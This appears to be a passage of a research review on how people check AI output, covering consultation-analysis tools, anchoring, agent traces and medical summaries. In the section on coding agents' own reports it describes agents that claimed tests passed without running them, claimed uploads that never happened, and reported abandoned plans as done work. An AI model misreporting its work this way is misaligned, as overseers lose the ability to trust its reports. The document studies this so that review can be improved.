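The experts evidently did not read everything. According to the Independent Water Commission's (2025) summary, which gives no sample size, the evaluation compared the AI with human reviewers on "a sample of responses". The announcement does not make clear whether the 22 hours are the experts' combined working time or the elapsed time. If they are combined time, the experts could have checked about 3,400 to 4,200 answers at Consult's usual pace, or half as many if two people checked each one. If ten experts each worked 22 hours, they could have checked ten times as many, still fewer than 50,000.

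A sample may have been enough. About 96% of the responses came through four campaigns, one of which produced 970 responses from a single template, and an official would learn very little from reading them all. Policy experts also read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one. Still, the 22 hours are a poor guide to how long it takes to review AI output in full, and comparing them with weeks of sorting by hand means comparing a partial check with a complete reading.

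The government also says that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, worth £20 million in staff costs. The tool's page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, gives £20 million as the estimated total that departments now spend on this analysis. The claimed saving is therefore the full current cost, with nothing deducted for sign-off or checking. The Incubator is still testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans a wider roll-out in 2027.

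### Reading a random sample by design

The Department for Transport does not require officials to check all of the AI's output. Its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), developed with the Alan Turing Institute, also generates themes and assigns responses to them. According to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), officials read a random sample of responses to check the list of themes, and can change the list. The AI then assigns all the responses to themes on the final list, and checking those assignments is optional. The department reasoned that people who answer a consultation are not a representative sample of the public, so exact percentages mean little, but a missing theme could hide an important point.

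To decide how many responses officials should read, the department built a model that estimates the smallest sample that would make them about 95% confident of not missing a main theme. Officials treat the estimate as a starting point and read more or fewer responses depending on what they find. A simple version of such a model uses the same arithmetic as the audit rule for dropping review. To be 95% sure of seeing a theme that 5% of responses mention, officials would need to read 59 randomly chosen responses. For a theme that 1% mention, they would need to read 299. These numbers are the same for 5,000 responses as for 500,000, so sampling saves the most reading on the largest consultations. When there are fewer than 50 responses, officials read them all.

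Fifteen CAT users said the theme review took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, ranging from 45 minutes to five hours. That is 96 seconds per response, four to five times the median check time in Consult. CAT's users had a harder task, because they judged the whole list of themes and justified each decision, and they often wanted to discuss changes with a colleague. At this rate, a sample of 59 responses takes about an hour and a half, and one of 299 takes about eight hours.

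Officials who sort by hand also start with a sample, and the department's guidance recommends using 100 to 200 responses to draw up themes. CAT's users may therefore read nearly as much at this stage as they would without AI. Most of the saving must come later, when the AI assigns the remaining responses to themes and nobody has to check them.

The department estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70% of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses and a million words. It did not run a trial. It based the estimate on rough survey costs, the experience of researchers who had sorted responses by hand, and estimates of the cost and time of using CAT. It also assumed that people would otherwise analyse every response rigorously, though it acknowledges that some large consultations have only ever analysed a sample. Compared with analysing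 a sample by hand, CAT might save much less time, but it would cover more responses.

The department's estimate of total hours saved seems high. It says that CAT has saved roughly 15,000 hours on 200,000 responses, or 4.5 minutes per response, though the average response is only about 40 words long. Even on the slower reading of DSIT's test, people sorted an answer by hand in 36 seconds, so 200,000 answers would take them 2,000 hours. Rigorous analysis may also include drawing up themes, getting second opinions and making corrections, which would explain some of the gap. But most of the claimed saving depends on an assumption about how long people would have taken to do the work.

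### Anchoring and agreement scores

People need to know how often AI output is wrong before they accept it unread. Both government teams measured this with an *F1 score*, which combines the share of the AI's themes that the reviewer accepts with the share of the reviewer's themes that the AI found. A score of 1 means complete agreement. For example, if the AI picks themes A and B and the reviewer picks A, B and C, the shares are 100% and 67%, and the score is 0.8.

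CAT scored 0.75 against people who had sorted the responses without seeing the AI's answer, and 0.93 against people who started from its answer and changed whatever they disagreed with. Some of the difference may be due to *anchoring*, where seeing the AI's answer first draws reviewers towards it. Reviewers need a reason to untick a theme the AI has ticked, so they may keep one they wouldn't have ticked if they had started with an empty list.

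However, the two tests differed in other ways. The blind test, in which people did not see the AI's answer, covered 9,098 responses to 11 questions, using themes that people had written. The other covered 720 responses to seven questions from different consultations, using themes that the AI had proposed and officials had revised. An AI may apply a list more accurately when it is based on its own. The human coding also varied in quality. CAT's average score was 0.82 on the three blind questions that two researchers from the department had coded, and 0.72 on the eight that the Turing Institute had coded with help from crowdworkers. With better human coding throughout, the gap between the two tests might have been smaller.

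Two people can also disagree about themes without either being wrong. A reviewer may accept a reasonable choice they would not have made themselves. In that case, the score of 0.93 fairly measures how much experts wanted to change, but it is less useful for estimating how many mistakes they overlooked.

Anchoring also makes it harder to interpret the claim that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with each other. In the DWP evaluation, all reviewers saw the AI's themes before choosing their own. They kept the AI's themes for 73% of answers, while two reviewers chose identical themes for 65%. Suppose two reviewers each keep the AI's choice 73% of the time, independently, and never make the same change. They would agree with each other on only 53% of answers. The AI would agree with each reviewer more often than they agreed with each other simply because both started from its answer.

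In the water consultation, according to the Incubator's summary, the two reviewers each left 64 to 69% of the AI's mappings unchanged, and at least one of them agreed exactly with the AI on 83%, so both kept the AI's choice on about 50% of answers. They agreed with each other on 55%, which means about nine-tenths of their agreement came from leaving the AI's answer alone. The announcement compares the 83% with the 55%, but the AI had two chances to match a reviewer, while each reviewer had only one chance to match the other.

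Consult did less well in the earlier test, in which policy advisers sorted the answers themselves. DSIT reports that the AI matched a senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for the two advisers. The AI has improved since then, so anchoring is not the only possible reason for its better results since. To measure anchoring directly, the Incubator could show the AI's choices to a random half of the reviewers and hide them from the rest. It could also plant some wrong themes and count how many the reviewers correct.

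### Displays that make reading faster

Grouping can also help people who do read the items. Researchers tried it on exam marking before language models. In *Powergrading*, Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende (2013) used a program to group similar short answers so that a teacher could mark a whole group at once. In *Divide and Correct*, Brooks, Basu and colleagues (2014) had 25 teachers each use grouped and ungrouped versions of such a display. The teachers marked substantially faster with the groups and gave students more feedback. Short factual answers suit this method well because many students write nearly the same thing.

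Online discussions are more difficult because a message's meaning can depend on the one it answers. "I agree" can support an insult or an objection to it. In *CST*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a tool for moderators that groups the messages in a discussion and names each group with a phrase from the original text. It selects messages from each group in turn and links them to the thread, so the moderator can see the original wording and the replies.

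In a user study, reviewers took at least 27.3% less time with the grouped evidence than with a reference display. Their decisions were at least 94.7% accurate, and they found the source of a message at least 97.3% of the time. This is better evidence on speed than the Consult evaluations, because Wang and colleagues timed people with both displays. But moderators who look only at the selected messages have not reviewed the whole discussion, so they can still miss harmful messages that the tool leaves out.

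The choice of messages matters separately from the layout. A moderator who reads the highest-risk messages first may spend the available time on several versions of the same insult. Wang and colleagues found that selecting across groups caught up to 3.3 percentage points more of the harmful messages than reading the same number in order of risk. The search theory behind Lijo's model would predict this. Wang and colleagues also had two language models rate different layouts of the same messages. The models rated the grouped layout higher for clarity and for how easily a reader could trace each message to its source, but these ratings are weak evidence of how carefully a person would read it.

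### Approval in batches

Reviewers can also approve a whole group without opening any of the items. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system to compare the tests and treatments on a claim with those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When they did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for denial, and doctors could sign off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

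That comes to about 100 hours. At an ordinary reading speed, 1.2 seconds is enough for about five words, so the doctors cannot have read most of the patients' files. A few doctors may have studied some claims closely, but they would then have spent even less time on the rest. The reading-speed test is much more conclusive here than for Consult, where reviewers had enough time to read but may not have used it.

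Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete, and disputed that its doctors deny claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. A patient whose claim the system wrongly rejects still has to pay the bill or appeal. If the doctor has not opened the file, the patient is likely to be the first person to check the decision.

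## When output is summarised: what reviewers read and what they miss

Some records are too long to read in full. *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* (Gross, 2026) quotes Joel Gordon, chief medical information officer at the health system UW Health, as saying that every patient chart is now as long as *Moby-Dick*. The novel takes about 14 hours to read at an ordinary speed, but a doctor in an emergency department has a few minutes. An AI agent that works on a long task creates a similar problem, because reading its whole *trace*, the step-by-step record of what it did, can take longer than doing the task.

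*Summarised output* is a shorter account of a longer text or record that the reviewer sees instead of the original or beside it. It takes less time to read, but it may leave out the step where something went wrong. A summary written by an AI may also contain new errors, so the reviewer has to check both the summary and the original.

In Lijo's model of checking, take the example where 10% of drafts contain a defect, and suppose a summary halves the time needed to find a defect but hides one in five. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.4, but the total effort per draft rises from about 18 minutes to 23, because the hidden defects escape however carefully the reviewer reads the summary. With these numbers, the summary saves effort only if it hides fewer than about one defect in eight.

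### Looking for errors in an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent operates a web browser while a person supervises. Its trace of the agent's work contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

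In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan or step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

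The most common error in the aquarium task, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. An estimated price looks much like a real one, so a person who reads only the final answer has no reason to look further. Many participants reviewed mainly the final answer, or opened the trace only if something looked wrong. They found the trace long and repetitive. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

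### Three ways to shorten the trace

The second study compared three shorter displays. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium task, one assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington state, whose residents pay less.

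Participants judged nine finished answers, three with each display. Two of each three were wrong. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

With the flowchart, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. The approach usually was reasonable, but the agent had made a mistake in one of the steps that the flowchart was not detailed enough to show. The specification worked better, partly because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Reviewing with it also took about a third longer, and participants went back to the full trace more often. Some disliked having a list of requirements with no account of how the agent had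 reached its answer.

Each display came with different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The difference between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23. The times include participants talking through their reasoning, so ordinary review would be faster.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking on a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

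The counts in this table follow from the paper's averages:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

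Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People who recognised a wrong answer did so 41 seconds sooner on average with the new display. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so *g* is −0.65, or roughly two-thirds of the usual spread. A randomly chosen successful judgement made with the new display would be quicker than one made without it about two times in three.

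The effect on accuracy was only *g* = 0.18. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the ordinary trace. The two extra correct judgements were about right answers, and participants missed as many wrong answers with the new display as with the trace. The largest effect, 0.85, was on their confidence when they missed an error. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this, because they had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, and a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick.

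The −0.65 figure for the speedup covers only the errors people found. Over all answers, the new display saved only 12 seconds, or 5%. It may have done little for accuracy because many participants looked up the answer themselves, which they could do equally well with either display. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life.

A study with 12 people can show how reviewers go wrong, but it cannot measure small or medium effects precisely. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately worse at the task or much better. The interval for the time taken to find errors just includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence starts at 0.01. A study would need about 140 judgements of wrong answers per display to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% in the share that people recognise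 as wrong, and this one had 24.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

Most people who use coding agents get a message in which the agent describes what it did, rather than a specially designed display. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the software's automatic log of each action in 5,851 recorded sessions of developers at work.

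On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model given only the message recovered about a fifth of the types of action in the log. Both numbers are low partly because the messages are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims, each of which could count towards only one action. A good summary also leaves out most of the files an agent opened. The 9.4% therefore measures how much the message condenses the work, and is only weak evidence of whether it omits anything important.

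More worryingly, reviewers cannot use how much a report leaves out to decide which sessions to look at more closely. Reports from sessions in which the developer later changed or removed the agent's code left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did.

Some messages also claimed results that the log did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no upload. A reader would be especially likely to rely on claims like these, because they seem to make further checking unnecessary.

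Agents often announce what they intend to do, but on average they did not carry out 28% of the steps they planned. When an agent kept to its plan, its report followed what it had done. The further it departed, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. A departure is not necessarily a mistake, and developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code after one. But a reviewer who compares the report with the plan may find that they match even though the agent did something else.

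A second AI used to check the report may accept claims that a person would reject. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check whether the log supported claims that simple text matching could not settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model marked 66 as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked only 36. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected only 7 that the person accepted. The sample left out the claims that were easiest to match, so it does not show how often reports are wrong in general. A stronger model might also do better.

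### What developers look at instead

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and instead reviewed the result afterwards, often by spot-checking it.

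Many developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. They put a lot of effort into drafting the plan with the agent, partly to reduce the work of review later. One said he looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what happened in between. The evidence on abandoned steps suggests that relying on the plan this way is risky, although the developers also gave agents small tasks, which leave less room to depart from the plan.

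Developers also relied on test results, which are much quicker to read than code. One thought people could stop reading the code altogether if they could guarantee that the tests covered everything the software had to do. Reviewers would then have to check the tests instead, and they would need to see the test program's own output, because an agent may wrongly report that the tests passed.

Others skimmed the agent's explanations, or asked it to draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. A diagram can reveal a missing component, but it is another summary by the same AI. Developers working with unfamiliar technology sometimes trusted the agent because they could not judge its output. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but his review may have added little because he lacked the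 knowledge to recognise a mistake.

One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Others did much less checking on prototypes they expected to throw away, which is sensible if a missed defect would do little harm. The interviews cannot show how common each habit is or how many errors it lets through, but they show that experienced users choose what to read instead of trying to read everything. Attention may also fade during a task. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and Dizon, 2026), a small study of software engineers, found that engagement with the agent's work declined as tasks progressed.

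### Looking up a fact and judging an answer

A better display can make an agent's trace much easier to use when the reviewer knows what to look for. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that separates an agent's reasoning from its actions and shows how long it spent on each part of a task. Eight participants answered questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard, such as which files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time.

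Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% with the dashboard explains part of that gap. Zhao and colleagues balanced the order of the two interfaces and told participants where to find the relevant information in each, so familiarity with one interface probably does not explain the difference.

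The gain in speed is much larger than in the Microsoft study, but the task was easier because the questions told participants which fact to find. A reviewer who has to judge a whole answer isn't told what to look for. AgentGUI could help a reviewer who already suspects that the agent skipped the tests, but the study did not measure whether it helps people form that suspicion.

### Highlighting likely errors

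Highlighting is meant to solve this problem by marking passages that may be wrong. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes a test of it that the consulting firm Accenture and MIT researchers ran with 140 of Accenture's research professionals. Participants had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles with the help of ChatGPT's output. An experimental tool marked possibly untrue statements in orange and listed in blue any material from the request that the AI had left out. It could also mark in purple any text that matched the request or known sources.

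*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment in which one group saw all three colours, another saw only the warnings about errors and omissions, and a control group saw none. People who saw all three colours found more errors and omissions than the control group but took longer. Those who saw only the warnings also found more than the control group, without a significant increase in time. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, written by the researchers for MIT Sloan Management Review, likewise reports higher accuracy without significantly more time.

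This is promising, because the blue list covers omissions, which a reader cannot find from the summary alone. The result also fits search theory, which recommends starting where errors are most likely. However, a time difference that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter, especially with 140 people split across three groups. Chakraborty is also Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, so the account is not independent.

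The value of highlighting also depends on how good the warnings are. A tool that marks most errors saves the reviewer time, but if it misses many, the lack of a mark may look like approval, much like the green ticks in the Microsoft study. Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of what kinds of error to look for. Chakraborty takes this as evidence that they overestimated their ability to spot errors. A simpler explanation is that the tool helped them with the text in front of them without teaching them much about errors in general.

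### Source links in summaries of patient records

A source link lets the reviewer check a statement without searching the whole record. Medicine has some of the best evidence on how much this helps, because doctors spend a lot of time searching records. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites estimates that outpatient clinicians spend nearly 80 minutes a day reading charts before appointments.

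At Duke University's health system, the Scout tool answers questions about a patient's record and links every claim to the note or test result behind it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 clinical staff ten patient cases each. The staff used Scout for five cases and only the record system for the other five, in random order. The tasks were realistic, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. With Scout, the typical time fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03.

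The researchers asked participants to verify their work, so the time with Scout includes whatever checking they did. Senior physicians then scored the results without knowing which involved Scout. Accuracy, completeness and relevance were all no worse by the trial's standard, which allowed a loss of up to half a point on a ten-point scale. This is much stronger evidence of a saving than faster reading alone, because the trial also measured the quality of the finished work.

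Another hospital study found that AI summaries saved little time. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients, the physicians had both the full record and an AI summary with references to the original notes. They took 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy was about 87% with it and 88% without.

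This study comes close to showing whether clinicians open the original notes. When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The share was 83% for questions about past heart procedures, but 28% for questions about why a patient should not take a common type of heart drug. Physicians seem to have chosen when to rely on the summary, perhaps because some parts of it looked less complete. Their answers were about as accurate using the summary as using the record, so skipping the notes did no visible harm here.

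Physicians who used the summary more also finished faster, but this does not prove that relying on it saves time, because they chose when to rely on it and may have turned to the full record for harder cases. Some found the references awkward because they had to scroll to the bottom of the summary to see where a statement came from. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians tried a design that avoids this by making every sentence clickable. They found it intuitive, but this kind of usability test cannot show whether they would catch more errors.

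Links save the most time when finding the information is the slow part of the job. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, the display paired each section of the AI's text with the relevant chart. The physicians rated this well for locating information, but they saved no time. Scout's users would otherwise have had to search the record for each fact, so links could save them more time.

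A link also doesn't show what a summary leaves out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* examined an early summary tool from the medical software company Epic at UC San Diego Health. The tool used only certain types of note, and its model could handle 8,192 tokens of input and output together, or roughly 6,000 words. Newer models can handle far more, but any tool that selects notes may miss an important one. A reviewer could follow every link in the summary, find each statement correct, and still not learn of a drug allergy recorded elsewhere.

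Clinicians' everyday use of the links is harder to study. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 people gave Scout over 11 months. They measured how often people used it, what they asked for and what it cost. These measures show that many clinicians found Scout useful enough to return to, but not whether they opened the sources. In a survey of 100 early users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient, compared with 3.6 minutes per task in the trial. The survey figure may be higher because one patient can involve several tasks, but users may also have overestimated the saving.

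While testing a task that drafts hospital discharge summaries, Duke clinicians also found an error that a link alone would not have exposed. The AI sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write dosing instructions could spot the mistake. Yeh and colleagues report that the team found it before any affected summary reached a patient's chart. The team changed Scout's instructions so that it copies medication details word for word and does no dose calculations, which lets reviewers compare the text directly with the source.

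## What makes reviewers check more or less: length, time pressure, trust and responsibility

A source link makes the evidence easy to reach, but the reviewer still has to open it. Whether reviewers do so depends on how much they have to read, how often it contains an error, how much time they have, how much they trust the AI, and who is responsible for the result. These conditions can change the time reviewers spend, the errors they catch, or both.

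### Long reviews and rare errors

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets, which Feigh described in airport screeners, the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues first tested it in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) add in *Too Much of the Same* that when targets are rare, people decide more quickly that nothing is there, and so catch fewer of them.

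Experts show the same effect. In *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe report that specialists who read mammograms missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common.

Detection may depend on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could similarly be good at catching an AI's usual wrong figures but miss an invented quotation because the AI invents one only once in a thousand drafts.

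This could make review weaker as AI improves. Suppose the effect is as strong for AI output as it was in the 2005 experiment, and a better model cuts the share of items with an error from 50% to 1%. For 10,000 items, the results would be:

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 5,000 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 350 (7%) | 30 (30%) |
| Errors caught | 4,650 | 70 |
| Items reviewed per error caught | 2 | 143 |

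The finished work is still much better with the new model, since 30 errors escape instead of 350. But the reviewers do far more reading for each error they catch. An employer who measured their catch rate on the old model would overestimate how much protection they give with the new one.

Making reviewers slow down may not help them catch errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was giving people occasional bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on their answers, and it also led to more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a possible reason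 why slowing down fails. They studied 60 people and concluded that most misses of rare targets happen when attention drifts. Disabling an approval button for 30 seconds would give a distracted reviewer more time without bringing their attention back to the work.

Adding reviewers can also fail. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer catches an error with probability p, the chance that at least two out of three catch it is

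p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors, for example, a majority of three catches only 35%. A rule that lets any one of the three stop an item would catch 78%, provided they make their mistakes independently, but it would also hold up more correct items. Reviewers who have all grown used to clean output are also likely to miss the same things.

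Epping and colleagues then tested a remedy on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The platform mixed in test images with known answers and gave workers feedback on those. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half the test images were cancerous than when a fifth were. An organisation could mix drafts with known errors into its reviewers' work and tell them afterwards what they missed. But if one draft in ten is a test, reviewers spend about a tenth of their time on drafts that nobody will use.

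### Does this happen with AI output?

Few experiments have varied how often an AI is wrong and then counted the errors people miss. *EduPanel* (2026) counted misses, but at only one error rate. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings. They caught 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off.

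Errors this common should not cause much of a low-prevalence effect, so the experts must have missed them for other reasons. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so a rating two points off may look like a reasonable disagreement. The AI's ratings also did little to mislead or help the experts, who changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

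The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings, and such false alarms become more of a problem as AI improves. At these rates, 1,000 ratings of which a quarter are wrong would produce 110 justified objections and 75 mistaken ones. If only 1% were wrong and the experts behaved the same way, there would be about 4 justified objections and 99 mistaken ones, and somebody would have to spend time on each. So it makes some sense to object less when errors are rare, but this becomes a problem when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

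Pesenti and colleagues found a different pattern in systems where an AI handles the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. In their experiment, 226 people classified galaxies as smooth or not smooth in 150 images that an AI had passed on. For some participants the two types were equally common, while for others one type made up 90% of the images.

Participants did worse on the *common* type. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 86% of the rare type correctly but only 62% of the smooth ones. People who saw an even mix got 72% of the smooth ones right. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer repeatedly. The equivalent in reviewing AI drafts would be approving twenty good ones and then objecting to the next few because it feels as if one of them ought to be wrong.

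What participants knew may explain why these results differ from those of the blood-cell experiment. The students who sorted blood cells knew what share was cancerous, while the people who classified galaxies did not know the mix and got no feedback. Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may therefore matter as much as the rate itself, as they did for the AI reviewer that Lijo misled about the drafter's record.

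Passing only doubtful items to a person also makes errors more common among the items that person checks. Pesenti and colleagues tested three such systems on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems passed on a tenth of the images, that tenth included 38 to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test images as in training, they would make up 12 to 16% of what the person sees, which should make them harder to overlook. But the AI would handle more than half of the collapsed lungs alone, and no reviewer would see the ones it got wrong.

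There is less evidence that reviewers of AI output get tired. Accuracy did not fall over the 150 galaxy images, but the researchers had chosen that number to avoid tiring people. Software engineers did pay less attention as a task went on, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the study had only four participants.

Reviewers may also check long output less carefully because it looks more thorough. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. These are poor guides to accuracy, since an AI can easily add pages and references to a wrong answer.

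*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if AI produces much more research on making AI systems safe than people do, reviewers may have to hurry through it. Training on human feedback also rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors may be the ones people find hardest to spot. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they give a reason to doubt that reviewers catch errors in AI output as often as they catch errors in human work.

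### Time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured both time and accuracy. In the main experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored one point and the second-best half a point, so a person who always followed the AI would score 70%.

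Half the participants saw a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. At zero, the numbers turned red, but nothing else happened. Some people saw the AI's advice straight away, while others had to give their own answer first and could then change it.

| | Time per puzzle | Score | Wrong or second-best advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no clock | 86 seconds | 66% | |
| No AI, clock | 44 seconds | 51% | |
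| Advice first, no clock | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
| Advice first, clock | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, no clock | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first, clock | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

When people saw the advice first, the clock nearly halved the time they took, saving 35 seconds per puzzle, but they accepted poor advice much more often. Their score fell by only 3 points, equivalent to 3 more wrong medicines per 100 puzzles, because most of the advice was good and people who followed it without much thought were usually right. By the break-even formula, hurrying is worthwhile if dealing with a wrong medicine takes less than about 19 minutes. The drop in score could be due to chance, but the true drop could also be large enough to lower the break-even point to 8 minutes.

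When people saw the AI's advice first and worked under time pressure, their review added only 4 points to the score they would have got by accepting everything unread, and they spent 41 seconds per puzzle. People without AI took 44 seconds and were much less accurate, so under time pressure the AI improved the quality of the work without saving much time.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work both with and without time pressure. Participants kept working quickly after the time pressure was removed. If this also happens in offices, a team that rushes its reviews during a busy month may keep rushing them afterwards.

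Asking people for their own answer first seems to protect them from bad advice. In the main experiment, some participants got a random mix of puzzles with the AI's advice shown first, puzzles they had to answer before seeing the advice, and puzzles without AI. Under time pressure, those who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found a similar benefit with software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. People missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks, and they raised no more false alarms. But answering first means doing the task unaided and then reviewing the AI's answer as well, which leaves little room to save effort.

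In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects professionals. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half the images.

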